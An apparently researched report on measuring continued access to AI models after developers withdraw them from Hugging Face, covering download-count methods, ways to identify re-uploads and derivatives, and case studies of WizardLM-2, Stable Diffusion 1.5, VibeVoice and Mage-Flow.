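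The 30-day count adds a further error by including downloads from before the withdrawal, but if the page stays up, those downloads can be used to work out daily figures for the previous month. Once downloads have stopped, the count falls each day by the number of downloads made 30 days before. Suppose a gated model had 300 downloads a day for 29 days and then 3,000 on the day before its owner stopped approving anyone. Its count would start at 11,700, drop by 300 a day to 3,000, and then fall to zero in one step. Somebody who began recording only after the closure could still detect the rush. The method fails if approved users keep downloading, if Hugging Face counts refused requests, or if it revises the count during the month. It also can't be used for a deleted repository, whose count is gone.

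For everything else, weekly differences in the all-time count are better. But a gap in the series may mean that the model disappeared or that the recording program failed. A contributor to *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* suggested storing a separate label for each case along with the raw counts.

### An interrupted time series with comparison models

An interrupted time series is a standard way to study an event that happens on a known date. The researcher fits a trend to the weeks before the event, extends it past that date and compares it with what happened. Since downloads tend to fall by a proportion each week, the fit works better on their logarithm:

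log of downloads in week t = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − T) + error

Here T is the week of the withdrawal, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The starting level is set by a, and the weekly trend by b. A decline of 5% a week gives b = −0.051, the natural logarithm of 0.95. The withdrawal's effect consists of c, the immediate change, and d, the change in the trend afterwards.

The choice of downloads to put into this equation needs care because the original's downloads drop to zero by definition when its owner deletes it. The total for all the versions that remain public can vary. Some demand certainly moves to copies. When Meta refused people access to its gated Llama 3 model, Choksi and colleagues found users in the discussion threads pointing one another to re-uploads.

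A trend fitted to earlier weeks cannot anticipate later changes that affect every model, such as a holiday or a major new release. Comparison models, which nobody withdrew, can account for these:

expected downloads = the withdrawn model's downloads before × (comparison models' downloads after ÷ comparison models' downloads before)

Good comparison models are similar to the withdrawn model in age, size and purpose, and their downloads rose and fell with its downloads before the withdrawal. The roughly 1,500 leading language models that Lambert and Brand track are a reasonable pool to choose from. *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, from Lambert's publication Interconnects, describes a later score that adjusts each model's downloads for its age and size, which makes it easier to find models that were about equally popular for their age.

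The method assumes that if the model had not been withdrawn, its downloads would have continued to follow the same trend as those of the other models. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the trends matched for several months before the withdrawal. If they didn't, there is no reason to trust the comparison.

The method also assumes that the withdrawal did not affect downloads of the comparison models. If people who could no longer get the withdrawn model downloaded a comparison model instead, and raised its count by 10%, the expected figure would be 10% too high and the withdrawal would appear to have reduced access more than it did. This problem is hard to avoid because the models that match best are often the ones people would switch to. Including some models that serve a different purpose reduces the error, but makes the group a looser match for the withdrawn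 model.

Nothing else may affect only one side of the comparison at the same time. A change in Hugging Face's counting rules cancels out if it alters all the counts by the same proportion, but the June 2026 revisions altered them by different proportions. The versions included in the total must also be of the same kind before and after the withdrawal. If users move from the original to a repository of GGUF files, where every file counts, the download count can change even though the number of users has not.

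To test whether a fall in downloads could be due to chance, the researcher pretends that each comparison model was withdrawn on the same date, calculates its expected downloads from the others, and compares them with its actual downloads. If the comparison models commonly end up at 70% to 140% of their expected downloads, then a figure of 73% for the withdrawn model is no evidence of an effect. The number of comparison models also matters, because with 19 of them, the withdrawn model would have the largest fall of the 20 one time in 20 by chance alone.

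### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a model gets 10,000 downloads in the last normal week before its withdrawal, and its derivatives get 6,000. Both counts had been falling by 5% a week. The owner then deletes the original. Four weeks later, re-uploads get 2,500 downloads a week and derivatives get 7,000, while downloads of the comparison models have kept falling by 5% a week.

After four weeks at −5%, each group should have 0.95⁴, or 81.45%, of its earlier downloads:

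| | Before | Expected after four weeks | Observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then re-uploads | 10,000 | 8,145 | 2,500 | 31% |
| Derivatives | 6,000 | 4,887 | 7,000 | 143% |
| All versions | 16,000 | 13,032 | 9,500 | 73% |

Ignoring the decline would give 25% for the re-uploads and 59% for all versions, so the simple difference exaggerates the loss. But the choice of scope matters far more than this correction. Depending on that choice, a researcher could correctly report either that re-uploads replaced less than a third of the original's expected downloads or that the model and its family kept nearly three quarters of theirs.

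Part of the gap between 31% and 73% seems to come from people who switched to derivatives, which had 2,113 more downloads than expected. If all of these extra downloads came from people who would otherwise have downloaded the original, re-uploads and derivatives together replaced 4,613 of the original's 8,145 expected downloads, or 57%.

The rest comes from the denominator, which for all versions includes 4,887 downloads that the derivatives would have had anyway. The same shortfall of 3,532 downloads is 43% of the original's expected downloads but only 27% of the whole family's. If the derivatives had started with 60,000 weekly downloads instead of 6,000, and everything else, including the 2,113 extra downloads, had stayed the same, all versions would have reached 94% of the expected total. People who wanted the original would have been no better off. On this measure, a model with very popular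 derivatives will look almost unaffected by its withdrawal.

The right scope depends on what people need the model for. A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the exact weights, so only re-uploads count, which gives 31%. Someone worried about what the model enables people to do should also include quantized copies and any fine-tunes that keep the ability that worries them. Adapters should stay out of both totals, because including them can count one person twice, for the adapter and for the re-upload it needs. Readers can apply their own scope if a study publishes separate figures for each group rather than a single percentage.

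Automated traffic can distort even the narrow figure. Suppose that automated tests made 6,000 of the original's 10,000 weekly downloads, that these would have declined at the same 5% a week, and that the tests failed once the repository was gone. People would then have made 3,258 of the expected downloads. If people made all 2,500 downloads of the re-uploads, the re-uploads replaced 77% of human demand, not 31%. Readers cannot tell from public counts which percentage is closer to the truth.

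The assumed rate of decline also affects the result, and its effect grows with time. After four weeks, the surviving versions in the example had reached 64% of the expected total if the assumed decline is 2% a week instead of 5%, and 90% if it is 10%. After six months, the expected total is about 9,500 weekly downloads at a 2% decline, 4,200 at 5% and 1,000 at 10%. If the observed figure were 4,000, the withdrawal would appear to have cut downloads by more than half at the 2% rate, to have hardly changed them at 5%, and to have been followed by four times the expected number at 10%.

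## Counting re-uploads and derivatives

Researchers have to find a withdrawn model's surviving copies before they can add up the downloads. The easiest way is to follow the links that uploaders declare between a model and the one it came from. Many uploaders declare nothing and some make mistakes, so a fuller count also needs evidence from the files.

### How declared links form a family tree

A Hugging Face repository can include a model card, a text file that describes the model. The card may begin with structured data, including an optional base_model field where the uploader names the model it derives from. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, the field holds one name or, for a merge, a list of names. The platform then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge, though the uploader can set the label by hand instead.

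A researcher who collects this field for every model can draw a family tree linking each base model (the parent) to the derivatives that list it (its children). Children can have children of their own, for example when someone quantizes a fine-tune.

None of the four labels fits a re-upload. If someone publishes the unchanged weights and names the original as the base, the platform will probably list the copy as a fine-tune. If the uploader leaves the base-model field empty, the copy looks like a new base model. A count of declared links therefore can't identify re-uploads.

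In the Model Atlas data, the relationship column that Hugging Face displays also has 11 different values instead of the guide's four. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, by the team that compiled the data (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), reports full-precision models labelled as quantized and quantized models without the label. It recommends checking the number format of the stored weights instead.

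Some uploaders didn't know about the `base_model` field. In julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, a Hugging Face employee suggested it to bartowski, a major publisher of quantized copies, who promised to include it from then on. Bartowski's earlier copies may therefore have no link. In *remove base_model*, another employee, victor, proposed deleting a link because a model had been listed as its own base, which broke the display of its tree.

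Developers often publish quantized copies of their own models, and Hugging Face recommends putting them in a separate repository that names the original as its base. A developer who follows this advice and later deletes only the main repository leaves an official quantized copy online.

### Two maps of the platform

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these trees. The team collected metadata for all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face, requested each model card separately, and found 191,072 declared fine-tuning links.

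In one of their trees, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them (12%), five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, were listed as direct derivatives of the IBM model. A count of direct derivatives would miss the other 128, which descended from two of the fine-tunes. Some lines of descent in the data run to nearly 40 generations. The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, a public tool that counts direct and indirect derivatives, follows the links for up to ten rounds, so it would miss the later generations of those lines.

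Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of a model as separate families, even if the developer released them together. They present this as a limitation, but it suits a study of withdrawals because the owner can withdraw each size's weights separately.

Horwitz and colleagues started from a list of 1.3 million models in hub-stats. They grouped the models by declared base, then inspected the 800 largest groups by hand and filled in missing links. More than two thirds of the models still had no known parent or child, and removing them left about 400,000.

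Some of those models are original work that nobody has adapted, so the full two thirds of the platform can't be counted as hidden derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models declare a parent. Correcting a count of derivatives requires knowing what share of *derivatives* declare one, which neither study measures.

People often cite a different figure from the same paper. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) credit Horwitz and colleagues with finding that over 60% of models have no documented parentage. Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models without any documentation, for models without a card and for the unknown part of their map. Elsewhere they put the share without a card at over 50%. Laufer and colleagues found that only 33% had no card. Their data is more recent, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large for two counts of the same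 platform.

Some types of derivative probably lack links more often than others. According to Horwitz and colleagues, people make many merges with a few popular programs that usually write the parents into the card. Laufer and colleagues found phrases such as "automatically generated" in about 30% of derivatives' cards, but only for fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests training software writes those cards. If that software also fills in the base model, declared links will undercount quantized copies more than other types.

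### Four ways to identify a copy

Researchers can look for undeclared copies by name, by file hash or by comparing the weights. Each method has its own blind spots.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared links | Derivatives whose uploader names the base | Copies with an empty or wrong field | Models with a mistaken declaration |
| Names | Copies that keep the model's name | Renamed copies | Unrelated models with similar names |
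| File hashes | Exact copies of a file | Quantized copies, fine-tunes, merges and repackaged weights | Repositories that share only a minor file |
| Weight similarity | Re-uploads and most derivatives that contain full weights | Models with added layers or deliberately disguised weights | Models that share an ancestor |

Searching by name works well for many quantized copies, because their makers often keep the base model's name and add the precision. It fails when someone wants to hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A search for "MiniCPM" would have missed Llama3-V. Name searches can also return models that aren't derivatives. A search for "Llama" also finds OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture as Meta's model but whose developers trained it independently.

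A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a different one. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan et al., 2025) compared hashes across Hugging Face. Of 5,688,779 files, 1,182,818 were exact duplicates, and about a third of repositories contained at least one.

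That third is not an estimate of how many repositories are re-uploads. Wang and colleagues found many unmodified copies of popular models, but they also attribute duplicates to tokenizers and configuration files that different models share. Duplicates made up 21% of the files but only 8% of the storage, so the average duplicate was much smaller than the average file, as we would expect if many were these shared files. To identify a re-upload, a researcher should match every weights file and ignore the rest.

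If the hashes of all the weights files match, the copy is the withdrawn model. A copy with no matching hashes may still be the withdrawn model, because splitting the same weights into a different number of files changes every hash. Wang and colleagues also calculate a separate hash for each tensor, one of the blocks of numbers that make up a model. These hashes can identify unaltered weights that someone has repackaged, but not a quantized copy, whose numbers are all slightly different.

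### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A fine-tune therefore stays much closer to its base than to a model that someone trained separately, even one with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues measure closeness by lining up two models' weights and counting the binary digits that differ:

bit distance = total number of differing bits ÷ number of weights

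They place two models in the same family if the distance is below 4, a rule that was right 93.5% of the time. That is accurate enough for their purpose, saving storage space, but not for finding the copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 models are relatives of a withdrawn model, and the rule is wrong 6.5% of the time for both relatives and non-relatives. It would find 935 of the relatives and wrongly include 6,435 other models, so only about 13% of its matches would be correct.

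The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built makes fewer false accusations. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and always samples the same positions. It then compares the sample with stored records of 37 base models. One of its four measures is the cosine similarity of the sampled weights *a* and *b*:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

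A score of 1 means the weights are the same apart from overall scale, and unrelated models score close to 0. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derivatives whose publishers had documented the base model, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It identified the right base all 13 times and made no false matches. But the test was small. Even if the pairs were independent, these results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 21% and a false-match rate of up to 2.8%. The latter would produce 2,800 false matches in a scan of 100,000 unrelated models.

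The tool also misclassifies some types of derivative. It classed one very light fine-tune as a quantized copy, and it classes 4-bit copies as fine-tunes because rounding changes the weights about as much as light training does. It identifies the base model correctly in both cases, which is enough to settle a dispute about origins, but a study of access also requires the correct type of derivative.

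Larger changes can hide a relationship altogether. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers built it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *SELF* (2025) reports that cosine similarity alone also misses some fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the similarity almost disappears after pruning, which removes part of a model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares singular values, which summarise how strongly a block of weights amplifies different inputs. Bin Adil and Aamir include such a measure because it still works after some deliberate rearrangements of the weights that defeat their other three measures.

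Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model may have learned much of what the old one could do, but it contains none of the old weights.

Some tests have a formal error rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates the probability that two independently trained models would look as similar as the pair being tested. Its test detected all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B, although its name doesn't mention Llama.

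If a copy is available only through a hosted service, researchers can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' outputs instead, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false match, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false match.

Identifying a model's exact parent is harder than identifying its family. Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct three known family trees from the models' weights and upload dates, and identified the correct parent for 79% to 85% of the models. An earlier method was correct for 19% to 51% on the same trees. To limit downloads, the team had kept at most three childless derivatives for each parent, so accuracy could differ in a family with thousands of them.

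Merges are a special case because they have several parents. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately:

merged weight ≈ p₁ × weight in parent 1 + p₂ × weight in parent 2 + …

Because Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model, they can search for the proportions of the parent models, summing to 1, that best reproduce the merge. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the researcher already has a list of possible parents. When the true parent was missing from the list, the method assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

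All these tests need a record of the withdrawn model for comparison, made before its removal or from a trustworthy copy. The record in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is about 1.5 megabytes, far too little data to run the model, so an archive could keep one for every popular model without redistributing the models themselves.

### What a copy proves about access

A re-upload that matches the original proves that the withdrawn model is still available, and a quantized copy is nearly as strong evidence. However, the 0.998 similarity for the 4-bit Mistral copy measures weights rather than abilities, so a claim about a specific dangerous or useful ability still requires testing the copy for that ability. People mainly use quantized copies to run a model rather than to build on it. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantized copies have no derivatives.

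Fine-tunes vary much more. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 23% of parent-child pairs have different declared tasks. If someone turns a text generator into an email classifier, the classifier's survival doesn't mean that people can still generate text with the original. A fine-tune can also have an ability that the original lacked or was trained not to use. Horwitz and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes recover a deleted model's weights from its derivatives, so a fine-tune may preserve more of the original than its behaviour suggests.

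A merge raises the same uncertainty, and the share of weights it takes from a withdrawn model doesn't show how much of that model's abilities it has kept. Only testing can show whether a merge with a 36% share has kept the ability in question or lost it entirely.

Adapters give no access without the base model. Wang and colleagues found 388 adapters (22%) in a random sample of 1,742 language-model repositories from five families.

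Download shares differ from repository counts because a few derivatives receive most of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues classified the most downloaded models by hand. Models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, those made by continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) for 16%, and quantized copies for 4%. The first two groups are both fine-tunes in the broad sense and total 37%. These percentages cover the first change to a base model. Second changes add further shares, including 5% for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which produces adapters.

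The same study also gives shares by year, which count every model that used a method at any stage:

| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The growth in quantization matters most for withdrawals, because quantized copies are the derivatives closest to the original. A popular model withdrawn today is likely to leave behind more heavily used quantized copies than one withdrawn in 2023. The shares cover only the most popular models, so they are weak evidence about the many adapters and merges that few people download. They also leave out re-uploads, because the annotators called a model derived only if its maker had changed the weights.

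### One family under seven counting rules

Suppose that a developer deletes a model and six other repositories remain:

- a re-upload
- fine-tune A
- fine-tune B
- an adapter for the original
- a repository with eight quantized files of the original, each at a different precision
- a merge of fine-tunes A and B

Every derivative declares its parents correctly. The number of surviving copies still depends on the counting rule:

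| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Derivatives that name the original as their base | 4 |
| All derivative repositories | 5 |
| All declared links | 6 |
| All derivatives, counting each quantized file | 12 |
| All declared links, counting each quantized file | 13 |
| Repositories that run without the original, including the re-upload | 5 |
| Repositories with the original weights or a quantized copy of them | 2 |

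Counting direct derivatives leaves out the merge, while counting links includes it twice, once for each parent. The eight quantized files differ in size and quality, but anyone who can run the smallest has access to the model, so counting them as eight copies exaggerates how widely it is available. Two of the rules give a total of five, but one includes the adapter and the other includes the re-upload.

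Two is the best total to use for a claim about continued access to the original. A headline could use the totals of 12 or 13 without being false, although most of the items in those totals are versions of one file.

Download totals can also count the same model twice. Horwitz and colleagues propose measuring a model's influence by adding its own downloads to those of all its descendants. For about half of the models that have derivatives, the descendants' downloads exceed the model's own. Suppose that fine-tune A has 400 downloads, fine-tune B has 300 and their merge has 200. On this measure, A scores 600 and B scores 500. Adding the two scores gives 1,100, which is 200 more than the three models' actual total because both scores include the merge's downloads. A researcher can avoid this by listing every descendant of the original once and then adding up their downloads.

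Laufer and colleagues avoid double counting in part of their analysis by keeping only the first parent that a merge lists. This works for studying the overall shape of trees, but in a study of one withdrawn model it would drop every merge that lists the model second, even if most of the merge's weights came from that model.

The quantized repository can inflate the download total too, since each person who clones it adds eight downloads.

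### When the parent repository disappears

A derivative's own card names its parent, so the reference remains after the parent's repository is deleted. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models at the top of their family trees (nearly 5%) were missing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had 3,038 broken references about half a year after Runway withdrew it.

Those references are good evidence that thousands of derivatives outlived the original, but weaker evidence of access, because Horwitz and colleagues don't divide the derivatives by type. They report that about half of the models derived from the previous version, Stable Diffusion 1.4, were adapters, and that adapters were more common among derivatives of later versions. Many of the 3,038 are therefore probably adapters, which can't be used without a copy of the missing model.

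The team put the missing model back into their data and reconnected its derivatives by hand to keep the trees intact. Without that step, a program that accepts only links to existing repositories would find none of the original's five derivatives in the small family above, although all five are still online. Fine-tunes A and B would look like base models, and the adapter and the quantized repository would have no relatives. If the program then discarded models without relatives, as Horwitz and colleagues did when preparing their data, it would delete the quantized repository from the study.

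The team attributes all 1,612 gaps to deletion, but some owners may have made their repositories private instead. Renamed repositories are easier to recognise because Hugging Face automatically redirects the old address to the new one, as Wang learned in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. Opening each missing parent's address before recording a deletion would therefore identify renamed parents, which would be wrongly counted as deleted if a researcher only compared the names on model cards with a list of current repositories.

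Links also change after a withdrawal. People who make new derivatives from a re-upload may name the re-upload as the base, so the family splits between the old name and one or more new ones. Owners of older derivatives can also edit their cards to name a re-upload. The number of broken references then falls even though every derivative is still available. To count the whole family, a researcher has to search for the original's name and the name of every known re-upload.

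Reconstructing the tree from the weights can also go wrong here. Horwitz and colleagues assume that a parent was uploaded before its child, which was true of 99.73% of the declared pairs they checked. A re-upload made after a withdrawal reverses this order, because it has the parent's weights but a later date than many of the fine-tunes. Under their rule, the re-upload would appear to descend from one of its own derivatives. Adding the original back to the data with its real upload date prevents the error, if somebody saved that date. Even that may not help for models older than March 2022, because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before then and gave all those models the same one.

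## Models withdrawn by their developers

The four best-known withdrawals by developers are those of WizardLM-2, a language model from a Microsoft research team; Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released by the New York company Runway; and two other Microsoft models, VibeVoice, which generates speech, and Mage-Flow, which generates and edits images. Downloads before and after these withdrawals can't be compared because no count has been found for downloads from the official source in the last normal week. The available dates, official statements and scattered counts show that copies of all four models survived withdrawal and that demand for those copies varied enormously.

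| | WizardLM-2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | VibeVoice 7B | Mage-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 15 April 2024 | October 2022 | 26 August 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
| Withdrawn | Within hours | 29 August 2024 | 4 September 2025 | About 30 July 2026 or later |
| Stated reason | Missed toxicity test | Models no longer maintained | Use outside the stated purpose | None found |
| What the developer removed | Weights and code | Weights and code | Weights and code | Weights |
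| Last official download count | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Earliest re-upload found | Before the removal | By 7 September 2024 | By about 3 September 2025 | By 23 July 2026 |
| Latest 30-day count for a re-upload | None found | 2.36 million (November 2025) | 7,410 (May 2026) | 7 (September 2026) |
| Official weights restored | Not by about December 2024 | Not when a user checked in 2025 | Not by July 2026 | No sign of it |

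Hugging Face's model lists show when a repository was last changed, not when it was created, so a re-upload dated "by 7 September" may have been created earlier.

### WizardLM-2

Microsoft's researchers announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours, Android Authority reported. They also deleted the blog post about it. The team had published two sizes, with 7 billion and 141 billion parameters, but press reports describe a single removal without listing the sizes.

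The WizardLM-2 team apologised on 16 April, explaining that it had not released a model for months and had accidentally missed "toxicity testing", a required check for harmful output. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a press report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, after testing whether it can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent content. The team had not run this test on WizardLM-2, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the model was unusually dangerous.

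Several people had already downloaded the model and republished it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A few hours is plenty of time for this, since a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the larger version, which is about 280 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, in about 40 minutes.

404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet, which is fair as a claim about the weights. The headline's claim that the model was "everywhere" is harder to defend, because several re-uploads show that the model was still available but not how many people had it. A download count saved before the deletion would not have helped much, because the model was online for only a few hours and there was no normal week to compare with.

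Some people could also use WizardLM-2 without downloading it. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for its customers, began hosting the 141-billion-parameter version just before Microsoft withdrew it, and then tested the model's toxicity itself, as it described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after Mixtral, the Mistral model Microsoft had built it from. A search for "WizardLM" among hosted models would not have found it, and people who used it through OctoAI did not add to any download count.

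In its apology, the team said it was completing the missing test quickly, which suggested the model would return. It had not returned to the team's own account by about December 2024. Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page from around then lists ten models, most recently changed first, and the first had last changed on 19 January, three months before WizardLM-2 came out. Microsoft could still have restored WizardLM-2 under another account.

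### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway's model was on Hugging Face for 22 months. Near the start of that period, Stability AI, which had helped to fund the model, called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal. The discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* records that Hugging Face flagged the repository as disputed and reserved the right to disable it, then closed the matter when Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request.

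Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024. The next day it called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The same article gives another possible motive. Stanford researchers had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, wanted distributors to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raises the connection in its title. The timing makes the question reasonable, but Runway's statement does not address it.

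Likes are the closest available indicator of the model's popularity before its removal. A copy of the page for *Delete* (2023), a change that a user proposed to the official repository, shows that the repository had 11,100 likes on 22 July 2024, but it doesn't show downloads.

A community account had re-uploaded the model by 7 September, nine days after the removal. It also re-uploaded a related model for filling in parts of an image. In November 2025, Hugging Face's list of the account's models showed 2.36 million downloads over 30 days for the main re-upload and 476,000 for the related model. These figures fit the earlier finding that two repositories with this model's name led the new models of 2024–25.

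This re-upload had probably become the usual source. In 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help reaching the original page in order to train a customised version. The user took the error for a licence agreement problem and asked Hugging Face to reset the agreement. Another user replied that the repository was gone and recommended the community re-upload, which had the same content. Developers also had to update addresses in their software. In *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (2024), a user proposed correcting ByteDance sample code that still named Runway's repository a month after the removal.

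The re-upload had 886 likes, 8% of the number the original had sixteen months earlier. Since programs don't give likes, the low count suggests that many of the 2.36 million downloads were automated, but it could also mean that people had little reason to like a model they already knew.

The account listed a single member, so one volunteer was supplying millions of downloads a month and could have ended them as abruptly as Runway did.

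Without Runway's last download count, nobody can calculate what share of the original's downloads moved to the re-upload. The re-upload's 2.36 million would equal 79% of the original's monthly downloads if the original had 3 million before the removal, but only 24% if it had 10 million.

### VibeVoice

When Microsoft withdrew its speech generator VibeVoice, what it removed depended on the model's size. Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's code page, *VibeVoice* (2025), and the weights of the large version followed a day later. Microsoft called this version both "Large" and "7B", while Hugging Face counts 9 billion parameters. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted those weights from Hugging Face and the whole code repository from GitHub, according to a notice posted that day on PyPI, an index of Python software. The notes to a later collection of VibeVoice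 models date the removal to 5 September, but the same-day notice is better evidence.

The smaller 1.5B version stayed online. In late July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 35,100 downloads of it over 30 days. A checker that looked only for "VibeVoice" would have found an official model online and missed the withdrawal.

Microsoft reopened the code repository on 5 September without the code. It explained that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and, according to the copy of the statement preserved in the PyPI notice, that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". On Microsoft's code page, the statement has the same date but now ends with only a note that the company has removed the text-to-speech code. This version no longer suggests that the withdrawal is temporary,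 so a researcher who classifies withdrawals as temporary or permanent could reach different answers depending on which copy they read.

Neither version mentions the deleted weights. Microsoft probably deleted them because of misuse too, since it removed them on the same day as the code. If so, it is odd that the company left the 1.5B weights available.

Someone re-uploaded the large version before Microsoft deleted it, or on the same day at the latest. The profile page of an early re-uploader, in a copy from 11 September, lists the model as last changed eight days before. It also provides an unusual comparison, because the same person had re-uploaded the 1.5B version, which was still available from Microsoft:

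| Re-upload | Official version still online? | Downloads by 11 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice Large | No | 18,200 |
| VibeVoice 1.5B | Yes | 278 |

The re-upload of the withdrawn large version had 65 times as many downloads as the re-upload of the small one. The withdrawal probably explains much of that difference, since anyone who wanted the small version could still get it from Microsoft. But part of the difference must come from the models themselves. Microsoft's instructions recommended the large version as considerably more stable, particularly for Chinese, so it might have been more popular anyway. Official download counts for both versions from early September would make the comparison much stronger.

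The re-uploader also had another repository labelled 7B, with 1,410 downloads. Adding these to the 18,200 gives about 19,600, though anyone who downloaded both would count twice.

By May 2026 a different re-upload of the 7B version was getting 7,410 downloads a month, according to a user's collection of audio models on Hugging Face. People, or their software, were therefore still requesting the withdrawn model almost nine months later. The figure is about a fifth of the official 1.5B version's downloads in July 2026. It does not show a fall from 18,200, because the two counts are for different repositories and no later count for the early one has turned up.

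Other copies got almost no use. One repository, whose owner duplicated the files from the early re-upload and thanks its uploader, was downloaded three times in a month. The collection that dates the removal to 5 September also took its 7B weights from a community re-upload, according to its notes. Because these copies descend from other copies, their number reflects people's habit of making backups more than it reflects demand.

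Some derivatives are also now listed under re-uploads rather than Microsoft's original. In August 2026, the page of one quantized copy listed five quantized versions of a 7B re-upload. A search for derivatives of the original could miss all five. Volunteers had also replaced some of what Microsoft removed from GitHub. A converted version of the 7B model works with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models, so its users don't need the deleted code.

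Searching by name is especially risky here because Microsoft has since released two other VibeVoice models. One of them, VibeVoice-ASR, also has a 7B label, but it is a speech recogniser, while the withdrawn model generates speech. In July 2026 it had 701,000 downloads over 30 days, and the other, a small real-time speech generator, had 649,000. A total for everything called VibeVoice would exceed 1.3 million and wrongly suggest that Microsoft had restored the withdrawn model, when its official collection still had no large speech generator.

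### Mage-Flow

Microsoft released Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026 as six versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, three for generating images and three for editing them, according to King of Computer Media's *Microsoft open source Mage-Flow image model* (2026). Its withdrawal is the most recent of the four and the least documented.

The only news report found of the Mage-Flow removal is *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, by Daily News on a small technology site. It reports "not found" errors for the official repositories and names three of the versions, but gives no reason for the removal. Users were advising one another to back up the official code repository on GitHub, so the code was still available then. The opposite happened with the small VibeVoice model, whose weights stayed up after the code was gone.

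The withdrawal date is also uncertain. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base* page, which holds one of the versions, was still up on 28 July with all its files. The owner of a later re-upload reports downloading the main version from Microsoft on or around 30 July, before its removal. If so, it was online for at least eight days. On the re-upload's page, the owner promises a checksum for every file, but the field for Microsoft's version number still contains the template text asking for one, so the record of where the files came from is incomplete.

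No source confirms that Microsoft withdrew all six versions. An August copy of Microsoft's *Mage* code page still lists them without any notice of withdrawal, but a third party made that copy and it may be out of date. Microsoft may also have made the models private instead of deleting them, in which case it could make them public again.

People began copying Mage-Flow long before it disappeared. The earliest re-upload found was online by 23 July, a day after the release, and had nine downloads. A quantized copy had 67 downloads by 26 July, and another user copied the faster "Turbo" version around 27 July. The official files were still online then, so the uploaders may have only wanted a convenient version for their own software.

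The latest dated count, from 8 September, is seven downloads in a month for another re-upload of the main version. This is the best evidence from the four cases that a model can remain available after a withdrawal while hardly anyone downloads it, but it covers only one repository. The re-upload from around 30 July displays no count because Hugging Face doesn't track its downloads.

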